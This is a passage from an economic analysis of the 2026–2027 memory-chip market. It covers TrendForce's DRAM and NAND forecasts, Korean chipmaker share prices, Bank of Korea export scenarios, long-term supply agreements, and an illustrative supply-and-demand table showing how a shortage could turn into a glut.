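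TrendForce still expected DRAM revenue to grow 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. Most of that growth would come from price rises that had already happened. If contract prices followed the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts until mid-2027 and then levelled off, they would rise only about 13% during the year, but their average would be 43% higher than in 2026. Revenue growth of 69% would then mean selling about 18% more memory. Chey expected demand to grow about three times as fast as that, so supply would fall far short unless high prices discouraged many buyers.

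The outlook for NAND flash was worse. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, TrendForce expected output to rise by 25% to 30% in 2027. It expected contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter and the decline to spread to all products from the second quarter. For NAND, the cuts by Chinese cloud companies were larger than the extra orders from North America.

In August, makers had reportedly sold nearly all their 2027 NAND output in advance, and some people in the industry expected the shortage to last into 2028. But being sold out is weak evidence that prices will hold. This also applies to DRAM, because makers had allotted their 2027 output but would settle many of the prices only near delivery, as 鲍 reported. However, DRAM has fewer suppliers than NAND and stronger demand from AI.

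TrendForce expected the shortage to ease years earlier than the memory makers did (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). The gap between TrendForce and Team Group was much smaller, since prices can start to fall a few months before supply fully meets demand. TrendForce's forecasts also call for caution, because it warned of lower DRAM prices in July 2025, just before the shortage began, and then underestimated the price rise in early 2026.

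### Share prices and the warnings from Korea

Investors began to worry about a glut while prices were still rising quickly. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that a strong rally in memory shares had stalled. That month the columnist Chris Bryant said the memory makers' profits would lead to trouble (*Micron’s massive profits are a guarantee of trouble*, 2026). In September, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for CSIS, warned of the risk of overcapacity.

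SK hynix's shares rose 10.9% on 28 October but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak. According to Ganglani, investors feared that slow data-centre construction and poor returns would lead AI companies to spend less. The shares had been up 154% for the year in May, so they were probably still at least a fifth above their January price.

Korean shares fell again after the American elections on 3 November because investors feared limits on new data centres. The main index lost 10.43% in three trading sessions, and Samsung and SK hynix fell with it. Lee (2026), in *Korea's chip-driven growth faces risks from potential US data center curbs*, notes that the effect on Korea's economy in 2027 would depend on whether any limits applied to projects already under way. Limits on new projects alone would reduce memory orders mostly in 2028 or later, just as the new factories reached volume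 production.

In late November Goldman Sachs thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years but was cautious about 2028, and it sharply cut its price targets for both Korean companies' shares, according to 第一财经's *需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

These share prices show that investors had become less confident about future profits, but not when a glut would begin. SK hynix's shares had also dropped sharply after the forecasts in September 2024 and July 2025 that prices would fall, and both forecasts came before the largest price rise in the company's history.

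In written answers to members of parliament in October, the Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's chip exports in 2027 could fall $50 billion to $100 billion short of its forecast if large American technology companies cut their AI spending. The bank assumed a 10% fall in chip prices and found that economic growth would be about 0.4 percentage points lower (冯, 2026, *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报*). Its August forecast for 2027 was 2.9% growth (凤凰网, 2026, *韩国央行，最新警告*), so the economy would still grow by about 2.5%.

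This "pessimistic scenario" is mild by the memory industry's standards. The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026) reported that Korea exported $56.4 billion of chips in October 2026, nearly 260% more than a year earlier. At that rate, $100 billion is less than two months of exports. A 10% fall would return DRAM contract prices only to about their level in the third quarter of 2026. If chip prices instead halved and volumes stayed the same, Korea would lose about $340 billion a year in export revenue.

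On 30 November the bank warned that the boom had come to depend on a small number of countries and companies. Chips made up almost half of Korea's exports, so changes in American AI investment could affect the whole economy.

### Whether long-term agreements hold

TechInsights expects long-term agreements to soften price swings. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* says makers also use these agreements to compete, and it warns of double ordering in servers.

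The agreements held in a first small test, when the Chinese cloud companies cut only purchases outside them. But these companies had little reason to break a contract, because they could still sell their services and DRAM prices were still rising. A customer that has to pay well above the market price for chips it does not need will have much more reason to break one.

Agreements that both sides honor can still make prices less stable for everyone else. Suppose agreements cover half of all DRAM and total demand falls by 5%. If customers with agreements still take their full amount, demand in the other half of the market drops by 10%. Prices on the spot market and in short contracts would then fall further than without the agreements.

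### When the new factories reach volume

Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects the new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, according to Herbst. Shih has warned that memory booms have always ended once supply from new factories arrived.

Supply forecasts rose sharply during 2026. The 4.8% annual growth that worried Choi in February would add 10% to 15% to DRAM capacity over two or three years. Counterpoint Research later expected capacity to rise by 50% between 2026 and 2028 and moved its timetable forward by more than six months. Deloitte calculated that the three leading makers might increase their combined capital spending by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027. Capacity will grow by much less than that, because part of the money pays for newer processes and more expensive machines.

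HBM may become easier to get only after ordinary DRAM does. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, and even at $5.50 it would earn slightly less per wafer than ordinary DRAM did in the third quarter of 2026. Makers therefore have little immediate reason to move more wafers to HBM, but they would have a good one if ordinary DRAM became much cheaper while AI demand stayed strong. A fall in DRAM prices could help chip designers build more accelerators.

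### Whether AI spending keeps growing

In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that capital spending by the major cloud companies would grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. It also forecast that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

These shares imply that the cloud companies' spending on everything except memory would fall in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027, including $93 and $202 on memory. That would leave $105 in 2026 and $95 in 2027 for processors, buildings, power and everything else. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's expectation that its revenue will grow by 75%, unless other customers buy most of the extra accelerators or the cloud companies spend much more than TrendForce predicted.

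Deloitte cites a much lower estimate for hyperscalers, in which memory accounts for about 30% of data-centre investment in 2026 and 36% in 2027. With the same growth in total spending, spending on everything else would rise by 37%. The difference matters because if high memory prices lead the companies to build fewer data centres, they will need less memory, which will push prices down.

### If demand growth halves as new capacity arrives

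A simple example with invented numbers shows how quickly a shortage could end. Its supply growth roughly matches Counterpoint's forecast. Supply in 2026 is 100, and buyers want 110 at late-2026 prices. Supply then grows 20% in 2027, 30% in 2028 as the new factories reach volume production, and 20% in 2029. Demand grows 25% a year at first.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 100 | 120 | 156 | 187 |
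| Demand if growth stays at 25% | 110 | 138 | 172 | 215 |
| Demand if growth halves from 2028 | 110 | 138 | 155 | 174 |
| Growth halves, and 10 units of 2026 demand were double orders | 100 | 125 | 141 | 158 |

If demand keeps growing at 25%, supply is still 13% short in 2029 and SK hynix's forecast looks sound. If growth halves, the shortage ends in 2028 and a surplus of almost 8% follows in 2029, even though demand is still growing. If some of the original demand was double ordering, the surplus reaches 11% in 2028 and 18% in 2029.

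Makers could avoid the surplus in the third row by limiting supply growth in 2029 to about 12%, for example by installing machines more slowly in finished buildings. CXMT, as a smaller maker, would have less reason to limit its growth.

A slowdown in AI could also lead makers to move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM. If they had moved a quarter of their HBM wafers back to DDR5 in late 2025, when HBM was about 6% of all DRAM in bits, ordinary DRAM supply would have risen by almost 5%. HBM's share was probably higher by late 2026, so the effect would be larger.
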